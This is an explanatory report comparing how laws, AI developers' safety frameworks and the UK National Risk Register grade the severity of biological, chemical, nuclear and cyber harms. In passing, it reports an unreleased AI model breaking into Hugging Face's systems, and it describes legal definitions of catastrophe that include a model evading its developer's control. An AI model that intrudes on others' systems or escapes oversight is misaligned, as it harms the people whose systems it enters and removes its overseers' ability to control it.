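# Putting biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber AI risks on a common severity scale

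## What does a common severity scale for AI risks measure?

A common severity scale expresses the harm from different kinds of disaster in one unit or set of grades, so that people can compare them. In AI safety, these are mostly disasters that somebody might cause with help from an advanced AI system: an attack with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on the computers that run banks, hospitals and power grids. AI developers, lawmakers and governments use such scales when deciding which dangers need the strictest precautions.

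Which of two events counts as more severe can depend on the scale. In a hypothetical example, an epidemic kills 5,000 people, and a week-long outage of power and payment systems costs a country $100 billion but kills almost nobody directly. The epidemic is far worse by number of deaths, but the outage probably does more economic damage, although a frightened public can make an epidemic very expensive too. Both events get the top grade on the British government's five-level scale for national emergencies.

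### Severity, likelihood and expected harm

Severity is how bad an event would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of severity and likelihood. An asteroid strike on a capital city would be extremely severe, but it is a very small risk because it is so unlikely.

Expected harm joins the two in one number. Take every event that might happen, multiply its probability by the harm it would do, and add up the results, usually for one year. With made-up probabilities, the two events come out like this:

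- Epidemic: 1% chance per year × 5,000 deaths = 50 expected deaths per year
- Outage: 2% chance per year × $100 billion = $2 billion expected loss per year

An epidemic with a 1% chance each year of killing 5,000 people has an expected harm of 50 deaths per year, the same as a hazard that reliably kills 50 people every year. But in 99 years out of 100, the epidemic kills no one. Multiplying probability by harm also leaves the units unchanged, so there is still no way to rank deaths against dollars.

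*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) expresses the expected harm from deliberate attacks as *N* × *P* × *h*, where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the severity, meaning the harm from one success. AI could in principle raise any of the three. In the paper's cyber calculation, AI raises the number of attempts and, for some classes of attacker, the success rate, while *h* stays fixed. A high severity score for a type of attack is therefore not evidence that AI has made that attack more dangerous.

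A yearly total can also be large without any single severe event. Most of the cyber harm in the same model comes from large numbers of small frauds and infections. Anterola and colleagues therefore caution that a yearly figure above $1 billion does not mean that any one incident reached that amount.

### Four kinds of harm, and what AI adds

Biological attacks cause illness and death, and a contagious disease can keep spreading long after the attack ends. Chemical attacks poison people nearby, so deaths and injuries cluster in one place and mostly occur soon afterward. A nuclear explosion kills by blast, heat and radiation, destroys buildings and can leave land unusable. This report groups radiological releases, which involve no nuclear explosion, with nuclear harm. They usually do most of their damage through contamination and fear. People in the field call all these risks together CBRN,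 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

Cyberattacks mostly cause losses of money, data and services. They can kill people, but usually indirectly. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the British government's worst case for an attack on gas infrastructure is a significant loss of gas supplies, in a country that heats most of its homes with gas. The government expects deaths in that scenario, and they would result from losing what the gas provides, such as heating.

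Industry descriptions of these harms follow the same split. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) surveys the practice of the Forum's members, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. It describes CBRN harm as severe, widespread and irreversible, and cyber harm as disruption to essential services with economic and societal consequences. So the CBRN and cyber literatures differ on which harms to count, even before anyone chooses a unit.

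Uplift is the extra ability that an AI system gives a person beyond what other tools already allow. If a search engine and a textbook would have given the same help, there is no uplift, even if the conversation looks alarming. It is hard to decide which other tools belong in the comparison. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that developers variously compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. If the baseline moves forward with each release, every new model can add only a little to the one before while the total danger keeps rising, and no single comparison will reveal the overall increase.

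Percentages can also mislead. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, so they want the increase in risk due to AI measured in absolute terms. An AI system that makes a rare kind of attack twice as likely may do less expected harm than one that makes ordinary fraud slightly easier.

### Deaths, money and tiers

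Most severity scales are one of three types. The simplest type counts deaths. A death toll is easy to understand and hard to inflate with accounting choices, but it leaves out the injured, the bereaved and people who lose power for a week, so the $100 billion outage scores close to zero.

A money scale covers much more, including damaged property, lost production and cleanup costs. It measures the outage well, but it measures the epidemic well only if someone assigns a monetary value to the 5,000 lives. Economists do this with the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. Without that step, the scale counts little more for each death than medical bills and lost wages.

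A severity tier is a band on an ordered scale that groups events of different sizes. Its definition can mention several kinds of harm, so a tiered scale doesn't have to choose just one. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of the state's internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), each acute risk in the register gets an impact level from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). Officials consider seven kinds of consequence, including human welfare, essential services, the economy, security and the environment. They score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes.

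The Frontier Model Forum reports that the UK classes an event as "catastrophic" if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. Either is enough, so the two opening events get the same severity rating. In its actual 2026 ratings, the UK Government likewise puts both a pandemic of an unknown disease and a national power failure at level 5, though it considers the pandemic much more likely.

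A law can be a tier scale with only two tiers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Anterola and colleagues summarise them, both define a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The epidemic is 100 times the casualty threshold, and the outage is 100 times the financial one if all of its cost counts as damage, which is doubtful for lost business. If those ratios were read as severity scores, the two events would be equal, but only because legislators chose to set 50 people beside $1 billion.

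Tiers also lose detail at the top. The top level of the British scale has no upper limit, so an event that kills 1,001 people gets the same rating as one that kills ten million.

### Why level 4 is not twice level 2

Deaths and money are measured on cardinal scales, where zero means none and every unit is the same size. This allows ordinary arithmetic, so 5,000 deaths are exactly twice 2,500. Tiers are ordinal, which means they give the order but not the size of the gaps. Finishing places in a race are also ordinal, since they show that the runner in second place beat the runner in fourth but not by how much.

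The British register, for example, assigns a range of probabilities to each likelihood level. Level 2 covers 0.2% to 1%, and level 4 covers 5% to 25%, so both the lower and upper bounds of level 4 are 25 times those of level 2.

Its impact levels span an even wider range. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons* reports that the 2020 edition called cyberattacks "minor" and associated them with tens of millions of pounds in damage, while a later edition associated "catastrophic" with tens of billions. Level 5 therefore represents roughly a thousand times as much monetary damage as level 1, though the ratio is imprecise because the figures come from different editions.

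Analysts can therefore rank tiers and count how many risks fall in each, but they cannot safely add or average them. The UK Government nonetheless used averages in its older *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*. It scored each emergency from 0 to 5 on five dimensions (deaths, illness or injury, social disruption, economic harm and psychological impact) and took the mean as the overall impact. Under this method, an event that scores 5 for deaths and 1 on everything else has a mean of 1.8, so it ranks below an event that scores 2 on all five dimensions. The UK Government's 2026 method instead bases the impact level on the most severe consequences, and a rule like that would rank the deadly event well above the other. Both methods are conventions, and the choice between them can reverse a ranking.

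A semi-quantitative scale defines each tier by a range of numbers, such as 10,000 to 100,000 deaths, rather than by a verbal label or an exact measurement. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets a developer report a risk either as "moderate" or "critical", or as a range of percentages beside a range of damage in euros. Numbers are sometimes more rigorous than words, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can leave out uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different domains or divide up resources, the two uses for which people most want a common scale.

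### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A threshold is a level that someone sets in advance and must act on if it is crossed. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are stated levels of AI ability that trigger safeguards. Meta, for instance, gives "PhD level proficiency in biology" as an ability that could matter in a biological weapons scenario. A risk threshold is a stated amount of harm and likelihood that someone has judged too much. Koessler and colleagues offer a template for one: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Aviation already uses risk thresholds. American regulators want the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to stay below one in a billion per flight-hour.

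Developers reasonably prefer to measure capability because they can test what a model is able to do. Risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model, how determined those people are and how well society would cope, none of which developers can test. Koessler and colleagues accept this and call capability an imperfect proxy for risk.

Nobody can tell how much harm a proxy stands for. A company might set its biological threshold at a level of ability that implies a large expected death toll and its cyber threshold at one that implies a trivial loss, or the reverse, and never find out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes OpenAI for giving minimal detail on how it determines the severity and probability behind its risk models, and for modelling risks only after deciding which dangers to track.

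Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. A company or regulator would first state how much harm, at what likelihood, is too much. Analysts would then map how a model's abilities could lead to that harm, and estimate the level of ability at which the risk becomes too high. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests for it. The estimate is the weak step, because there are few past incidents to learn from and a company that wants to release a model has a strong incentive to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues would therefore let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. That seems right for now, though it leaves a lot to judgement, which will often be the company's own.

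A shared unit also doesn't settle how much harm is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of existing safety rules that all count deaths. The acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people still varies by a factor of 100,000 across industries and countries, from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

### Who needs a common scale

Different users need different things from a common severity scale. Legislators need a threshold, which can be crude as long as courts and companies can tell which side of it an event falls on. Emergency planners need a ranking. The UK Government says that standard scales let planners and businesses compare threats and prioritise their actions. For AI, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) similarly presents a comparable system for identifying risks as a basis for shared vocabulary and for setting priorities.

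Developers need a scale to decide when to apply safeguards, and outsiders need one to check those decisions. Anterola and colleagues argue that when thresholds are not comparable, a company can adopt a weaker threshold than its rivals while claiming a similar commitment to safety, which puts pressure on the rivals to weaken theirs.

The most demanding use is dividing up effort, such as deciding how many of a laboratory's 20 safety researchers should work on biology and how many on cyber. Koessler and colleagues see this as a main attraction of measuring both in the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars, since a company could then hold every domain to the same level of risk. They add that good risk estimates would bring this benefit even without formal thresholds. A ranking isn't enough, because the laboratory needs to know how much worse one danger is than another. It also needs to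 know how likely each danger is and how much harm an extra researcher would prevent, which are not questions about severity.

Anterola and colleagues measure cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties, then tie each to its own threshold in the legal definition, $1 billion for cyber harm and 50 deaths for biological harm. They prefer this to converting casualties into dollars, which would be contestable, and they regard the result as a common measure. It can be used to check whether either danger meets its threshold. But the laboratory can't use it to decide where to put its researchers unless someone also decides that 50 deaths and $1 billion are equally bad, which is the conversion the method was meant to avoid.

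## How do AI developers and lawmakers define severe harm?

Published definitions vary widely in how large an event must be to count as severe. California's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. OpenAI's framework for its own decisions sets the threshold at thousands of people, and Google DeepMind has used the term "severe harm" without a number. None of the definitions with numbers gives a probability. They usually set one threshold for people and another for money, and an event needs to reach only one of them.

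### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York then amended its RAISE Act to match, and the Illinois legislature sent a similar bill, SB 315, to its governor on June 26, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical to those in California and New York.

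Under these laws, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that an advanced AI model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The largest developers must publish a framework for these risks, with thresholds, safeguards and plans for responding to incidents, but a model that poses such a risk is not automatically illegal.

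Serious injuries count the same as deaths, so a chemical leak that seriously injures 60 people and kills nobody qualifies as severe harm, just as one that kills 60 would.

The words "single incident" matter most for cyber harm. The small frauds and infections that dominate Anterola and colleagues' cyber model could cost many billions of dollars a year without meeting the legal definition.

Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that intangible property counts toward the $1 billion threshold but a fall in the value of shares does not. For example, if hackers cripple a company and its stock market value drops by $5 billion, none of that drop counts.

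The laws also limit how the AI model must be involved. Gluck lists three routes to a catastrophe:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be a crime if a person did it, with no meaningful human intervention.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

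The laws treat biological and cyber harm differently, even though the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion apply to both. Helping with a weapon is enough to qualify, but in a cyberattack the model has to act more or less alone. If a terrorist group gets expert-level help from a model and kills 60 people with a pathogen, that fits the first route. But if a criminal gang gets equally good help from the same model, directs a cyberattack itself and causes $2 billion in damage, that fits none of the routes on a plain reading, because people ran the attack.

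Harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count, a rule that roughly puts the idea of uplift into law. New York's amendments, however, broadened its law on causation. Gluck reports that earlier language would have required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor" in it. The law now requires only a material contribution.

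### OpenAI's higher bar

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which AI abilities the company tests for and what safeguards it requires before releasing a model. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with many smaller harms.

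OpenAI's figure for people is 40 times the one in the state laws, and its figure for money is 200 times theirs, if "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion. Read literally, OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes an epidemic that kills 5,000 people but not a week-long outage that costs $100 billion. The definition mentions neither epidemics nor outages, but its numbers make it easier for an epidemic to qualify. The gap between the two ratios is a little smaller than it looks, because OpenAI's "economic damage" covers more kinds of loss than the "property damage" in the state laws.

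OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if it passes five tests, one of which is severity. There must also be a plausible route from AI to the harm, and a way to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021. Fixing the date keeps the baseline from moving forward with every release. Finally, the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

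Three areas pass all of OpenAI's five tests: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means AI that speeds up AI research. Nuclear and radiological weapons do not, and OpenAI lists them only as a subject for research. Low severity is unlikely to be the reason, because a single nuclear explosion could kill far more than a few thousand people. OpenAI has since said that the materials are scarce and the information is secret, which makes the danger hard to study outside classified settings. An area's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence about how severe a disaster there would be.

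OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each area it tracks, but connects them to harm unevenly. For biology, it warns that the kind of threat behind the Critical threshold could cause millions of deaths. For cybersecurity, it warns of "catastrophe" from attacks on military or industrial systems but gives no number of deaths or dollars. At either Critical threshold, OpenAI must stop developing the model further until it has specified adequate safeguards, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the two thresholds represent similar amounts of harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which first placed one of the company's models at the Critical cyber level, explains the threshold as an ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This definition does not specify how much damage would follow.

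OpenAI puts biological and chemical threats in one category. It considers biological threats potentially more severe, so it prioritizes testing biological abilities and uses the results as the indicator for the whole category.

A definition of severe harm can also lead a developer to stop tracking a danger. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion, and its Critical threshold described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025, saying it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this unconvincing. He accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem but doesn't think that relieves OpenAI of responsibility. His objection has some force, because a framework that measures harm in deaths and financial losses will tend to miss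 a slow corruption of public debate, which is very hard to express in either.

### A second definition for the law

In May 2026, OpenAI began covering persuasion again, under the name "harmful manipulation", which includes interference in elections. The term appears in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, including California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework also covers cyber offense, CBRN and loss of control. Its cyber category includes making attacks easier for human criminals, which California's definition seems to leave out.

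In this document, OpenAI's example threshold for severe harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. The first figure doesn't include injuries, so an attack that kills ten people and seriously injures 200 would meet California's test but fall short of OpenAI's number. OpenAI could still count such an attack as severe harm, since the threshold is only an example. OpenAI also acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

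The casualty figure is about a fortieth of the one in the Preparedness Framework, but the capability thresholds are barely lower. The legal framework has three tiers for CBRN, and the second and third repeat the High and Critical thresholds for biology almost word for word. The top cyber tier is likewise the old Critical threshold. One threshold may suit both definitions, since a model that helps a novice kill 50 people with a pathogen may help the same novice kill thousands. But the match suggests that OpenAI did not derive its thresholds from either casualty figure, although Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving thresholds this way.

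The European code lets developers grade a risk in words or in ranges of percentages and euros. OpenAI describes its tiers by what a model can do. The company reports that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber offense and loss of control, but its published tiers contain no percentages or euro amounts.

The Preparedness Framework is due for replacement. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on August 18 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching Critical thresholds. The company presented its new safety measures as part of a broader tightening, not simply a reaction to the breach. The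 posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from October 7 to November 9, 2026 include no new version, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI applied one of the old levels to a new product on November 5. A rewrite could change the severity figures, the thresholds or both.

### Definitions in words

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of "catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risks "below acceptable levels". To check that promise, an outsider would need to know how much harm is catastrophic and how much risk is acceptable.

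Anthropic's choice of which domains to cover has mattered more than the words it uses to describe severity. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* describes an earlier version with two main capability thresholds, one for CBRN weapons and one for AI that can do complex AI research on its own. Cyberattacks had no separate threshold, so even a very large estimate of cyber losses would not have triggered stricter safeguards under those thresholds. Anthropic (2026) issued a third version of the policy in February 2026. In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match the danger more closely.

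Other companies' definitions appear in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment by SaferAI. Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but doesn't define "heightened risk" or "severe harm". Meta lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. It gives no dollar figure for that damage, but its description covers the combined harm from smaller crimes, which a "single incident" rule misses. xAI's definition is closest to those in the state laws. Its threshold for misuse is over 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure.

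The table sets the definitions side by side. Where a row has two figures, either one is enough.

| Who | People | Money | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | "Foreseeable and material" |
| OpenAI, for its own decisions | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No figure |
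| OpenAI, for legal compliance | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property damage or losses | "Foreseeable and material" |
| xAI, for misuse | More than 100 dead | More than $1 billion in damage | No figure |
| Anthropic, 2025 | "Catastrophic harm" | No separate figure | "Acceptable levels" |
| Google DeepMind, as assessed | "Severe harm" | No separate figure | "Heightened risk" |
| Meta, as assessed | Outcomes described in words | Outcomes described in words | No figure |

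Each definition is easy to apply because either deaths or dollar losses can meet it, so the two don't have to be added together. The paired thresholds also imply a rough exchange rate between deaths and dollars, which differs between OpenAI's two documents.

Some policies also contain clauses that can weaken a definition without changing its wording. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the company might lower the safeguards it required of itself if a rival released a dangerous model without equivalent ones, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI also has a clause on marginal risk. Such clauses leave the possible death toll unchanged but reduce the share of the danger for which the company holds itself responsible. If several companies reason this way, the total risk can be large while each regards its own part as minor.

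### How likely is too likely?

The company frameworks largely originate from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where AI developers promised to publish their approach to managing catastrophic risks. Twelve had done so by the time of SaferAI's assessment: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had made the commitment but published nothing, and Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed it.

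SaferAI's researchers scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. Several criteria concern risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. Meta scored 75% for describing its tolerance in words, OpenAI and xAI scored 50%, and Google DeepMind scored 10%. No company scored above 10% for attaching probabilities to that description. All twelve scored 0% on the most demanding criterion, which required a tolerance expressed as a number for severity multiplied by a number for probability, the same calculation as expected harm.

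A severity figure alone shows little about how cautious a company is. Suppose two companies both define severe harm as 2,000 deaths, but one accepts a 0.1% chance of it each year and the other a 5% chance. Their published definitions would look the same, even though the first company tolerates 2 expected deaths per year and the second tolerates 100.

NVIDIA scores risks by multiplying likelihood, severity and "observability", but it still got 0% because it doesn't say what score is too high.

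The result needs some qualification. SaferAI examined only published frameworks, so a company might have a numerical tolerance that it hasn't published. The researchers based their criteria on an earlier proposal, led by one of them, that drew on established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They describe the standard as aspirational. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, though G42 scored 0% here, like every other company. The Anthropic score applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

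Even so, the zeros on severity multiplied by probability are unusual within the assessment, because none of the twelve companies had a practice that the others could adopt. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and SaferAI calculated that a company could reach 54% by adopting the best existing practice among the twelve on each criterion.

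## How do governments compare pandemics, weapons attacks and cyberattacks?

Governments were ranking different kinds of disaster before AI developers were. The British government also gives a range of probabilities for each one, which the developers' frameworks do not. Its National Risk Register covers 95 risks and linked scenarios, including pandemics, chemical attacks, cyberattacks and heatwaves, and plots them on one chart of severity against likelihood. In the July 2026 edition, a pandemic and a failure of the water supply fall in the same square of the chart. But the top severity grade covers a wide range, since it starts at just over 1,000 deaths and British officials have planned for a pandemic that kills about 840,000 people. The United States has instead listed deaths, economic losses and other harms separately, while Switzerland converts damage into francs.

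### How Britain scores a disaster

Each score starts with a reasonable worst-case scenario. According to an internal guide published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the Cabinet Office, which coordinates emergency planning, sends a spreadsheet to the department responsible for the risk. Officials there enter the scenario's likelihood and impacts, using the same criteria for every risk. Expert panels then challenge the scores, partly to resolve inconsistencies.

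Officials score impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international relations. Public behaviour includes outrage, and international relations includes damage to Britain's influence abroad. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) gives examples for deaths and economic cost:

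| Impact level | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The threshold for deaths rises about fivefold from one level to the next, but the threshold for costs rises tenfold, so the cost treated as equivalent to one death is greater at higher levels. Level 2 starts at nine deaths or about £10 million, which is roughly £1.1 million per death. Level 5 starts at about 1,000 deaths or £10 billion, which is roughly £10 million per death. This probably results from choosing round numbers rather than from a belief that each life is worth more in a bigger disaster.

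The human welfare score counts deaths "directly attributable" to the incident. Deaths from a virus meet this test more easily than deaths from a power cut, because people may die days after a power cut from another immediate cause.

### The average or the worst consequence

In the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015), officials averaged a risk's scores. The government's 2026 method uses the most severe consequences instead, though its wording leaves some doubt about whether a single 5 is always enough to set the overall score. The rule for the editions in between is unclear. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which covers the 2023 edition, says only that officials combined the scores, without giving a formula, and the 2025 edition has the same wording.

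Some invented scores show how much depends on the rule:

| Invented event | Scores on the seven dimensions | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 5 on three, 3 on four | 3.9 | 5 |
| Water failure | 5 on one, 2 on six | 2.4 | 5 |
| War near Britain's allies | 4 on all seven | 4.0 | 4 |

Ranking the events by mean score puts the war first and the water failure a distant third, while ranking them by highest score puts the pandemic and the water failure in a tie for first and the war last. The highest score is arguably the better guide for emergency planners, because a city without water needs help even if the other consequences are mild. But it does not show whether an event is severe in one respect or in five.

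The highest score also changes more than the mean in response to new evidence. Suppose a risk scores 1 on every dimension, and then officials raise its score for essential services to 5. Its highest score rises to 5, but its mean rises only to about 1.6.

The real water risk made the same jump, from the "minor" row of the chart in January 2025 to the "catastrophic" row 18 months later. The UK Government attributes this to further analysis, which found much more significant effects on essential services than it had expected. Without the seven separate scores, an outsider can't tell how much of the jump came from that analysis and how much from the way officials combined the numbers.

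### Where the dangers sit in 2026

The likelihood in the table below is the chance that the scenario happens at least once within two years for deliberate attacks, or within five years for everything else.

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 5 | 5–25% | Five years |
| Water infrastructure failure | 5 | 5–25% | Five years |
| National power failure | 5 | Under 5% | Five years |
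| Larger CBRN attacks | 5 | Under 1% | Two years |
| Medium CBRN attacks | 4 | 1–5% | Two years |
| Smaller CBRN attacks | 2 | 5–25% | Two years |
| Digital resilience failure | 4 | 5–25% | Five years |
| Cyberattacks on infrastructure | 3 | 5–25% | Two years |

Splitting CBRN attacks by size makes the chart more informative because it shows that officials think larger attacks are less likely and that the worst would be catastrophic. Cyberattacks on infrastructure have a single position, although the 2025 edition listed separate scenarios for gas, electricity, fuel and nuclear sites. If one of those scenarios is far worse than the rest, the chart doesn't show it.

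The single position is an average, because the UK government grouped its most secret risks in 2025 to protect sensitive information and plotted each group at the average of its members' scores. The CBRN entries are also averages, as the Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks* notes for the 2023 edition, but each covers a narrower range of attack sizes.

Averaging levels makes a group look milder than it is. For example, if a group contains one attack that would kill 5,000 people (level 5) and one that would kill five (level 1), the average level is 3, or 41 to 200 deaths, but the average death toll is about 2,500, which is level 5. In 2015, the UK government averaged the dimensions of each risk but paid particular attention to impact scores within a group so that the chart would not undervalue the most serious risks. By 2025, officials were averaging the levels within each group.

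The 2026 edition of the UK's National Risk Register has several new cyber scenarios. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the register gives cyberattacks on data centres, water systems and the police each a 5–25% likelihood and a moderate impact, which means up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

Officials therefore rate the loss of water as catastrophic when infrastructure fails but only moderate when hackers cause it, even though the hacking scenario involves a large population and several months of recovery. Similarly, they rate national disruption to data centres at level 4 and a cyberattack on one or more sites at level 3. The scenarios probably differ in size, and each score applies to one scenario rather than a type of danger, so the scores don't show that cyberattacks are generally less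 harmful than accidents.

Some of the scores are also very uncertain. One example is the score for a digital resilience failure, a mass outage like the one in July 2024, when a fault at the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the government puts its likelihood anywhere from 1% to over 25% and its impact from moderate to catastrophic. That covers three likelihood bands and three impact levels, or nine of the chart's 25 squares. The central estimate is in the same square as an outbreak of an emerging infectious disease such as Ebola.

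AI has no square of its own on the chart because the UK Government treats it as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually weakens the economy or security, and assesses chronic risks by a separate method. Departments must show how AI affects the acute risks they are responsible for, so its influence should appear as a higher likelihood or impact for risks such as cyberattacks. However, the chart does not show how much of any score is due to AI, which a developer trying to measure uplift would want to know.

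### A pandemic and a water failure in one square

The chart in the UK Government's guide has two risks, the pandemic and the water failure, in the square for catastrophic impact and a 5–25% likelihood. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from BCI, a professional body for business continuity, gives the same account of the new register and describes the two risks as the most severe Britain faces.

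For the pandemic scenario in the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office assumed an "unmitigated" respiratory disease in which 4% of people who fall ill need hospital care and 2.5% of people who fall ill die. The 2026 guide assumes that up to half the population falls ill. In a country of about 67 million people, those rates would lead to up to about 1.3 million hospital patients and 840,000 deaths.

That is 840 times the death toll at which level 5 starts. If the scale continued in the same fivefold steps, level 5 would end at 5,000 deaths, level 6 at 25,000, level 7 at 125,000 and level 8 at 625,000, which would put the pandemic at level 9.

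An earlier assessment released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry assumed that pandemic influenza could kill up to 750,000 people. The extra 90,000 deaths in the later scenario would be a national catastrophe in themselves, but they don't raise a score that is already at the maximum. Officials could still raise the likelihood, and they did so when they rewrote the pandemic scenario after COVID-19 so that it no longer assumed a single disease, according to another document from the Inquiry.

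The water scenario would cause far fewer deaths. In 2023, the Cabinet Office's *Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water* described the failure of one or more treatment works in one region. The 2026 guide warns that an outage lasting weeks or months, or one affecting hundreds of thousands of customers, could overwhelm the normal response, and that the authorities might consider evacuating people to areas with water. Hospitals and care homes would struggle. These effects could justify the top grade for essential services, but nothing in the scenario suggests hundreds of thousands of deaths.

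The British score also mostly leaves out the pandemic's victims abroad, because officials focus on harm inside the country even when the disaster is global. If half the world fell ill and 2.5% of those people died, the death toll would be about 100 million. A regional water failure would have few victims abroad. A national count is reasonable for the British government, but an AI developer with users in most countries would need a global one, which would put the two risks even further apart.

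Scoring one scenario at a time also hides the links between them. A national power failure would quickly stop water, sewage, fuel and communications, so it could cause much of the water scenario. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) similarly finds British emergency plans largely out of date because they deal with a power cut, a cyberattack or a biochemical hazard but not with several emergencies at once.

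### Two years or five

Officials assess the likelihood of attacks over two years because malicious threats can change much faster than natural hazards and accidents. This makes sense for each risk alone, but it means that the same likelihood level covers different periods for a cyberattack and a pandemic.

The chances of a pandemic and an attack can be compared by converting both to a yearly chance. If an event has the same chance *p* every year, the chance of five years without it is (1 − *p*)⁵. A 25% chance of at least one event in five years leaves a 75% chance of none. The fifth root of 0.75 is about 0.944, so *p* is about 5.6%. For attacks, the calculation uses the square root because the period is two years.

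| Likelihood level | Chance over the whole period | Yearly chance, hazards and accidents | Yearly chance, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.04% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 5.6% | Over 13.4% |

At the same likelihood level, an attack is about two and a half times as likely per year as a natural hazard or an accident. For example, the new cyberattack scenarios and the pandemic are all at level 4, but the yearly chance is 2.5–13.4% for each cyberattack and 1–5.6% for the pandemic.

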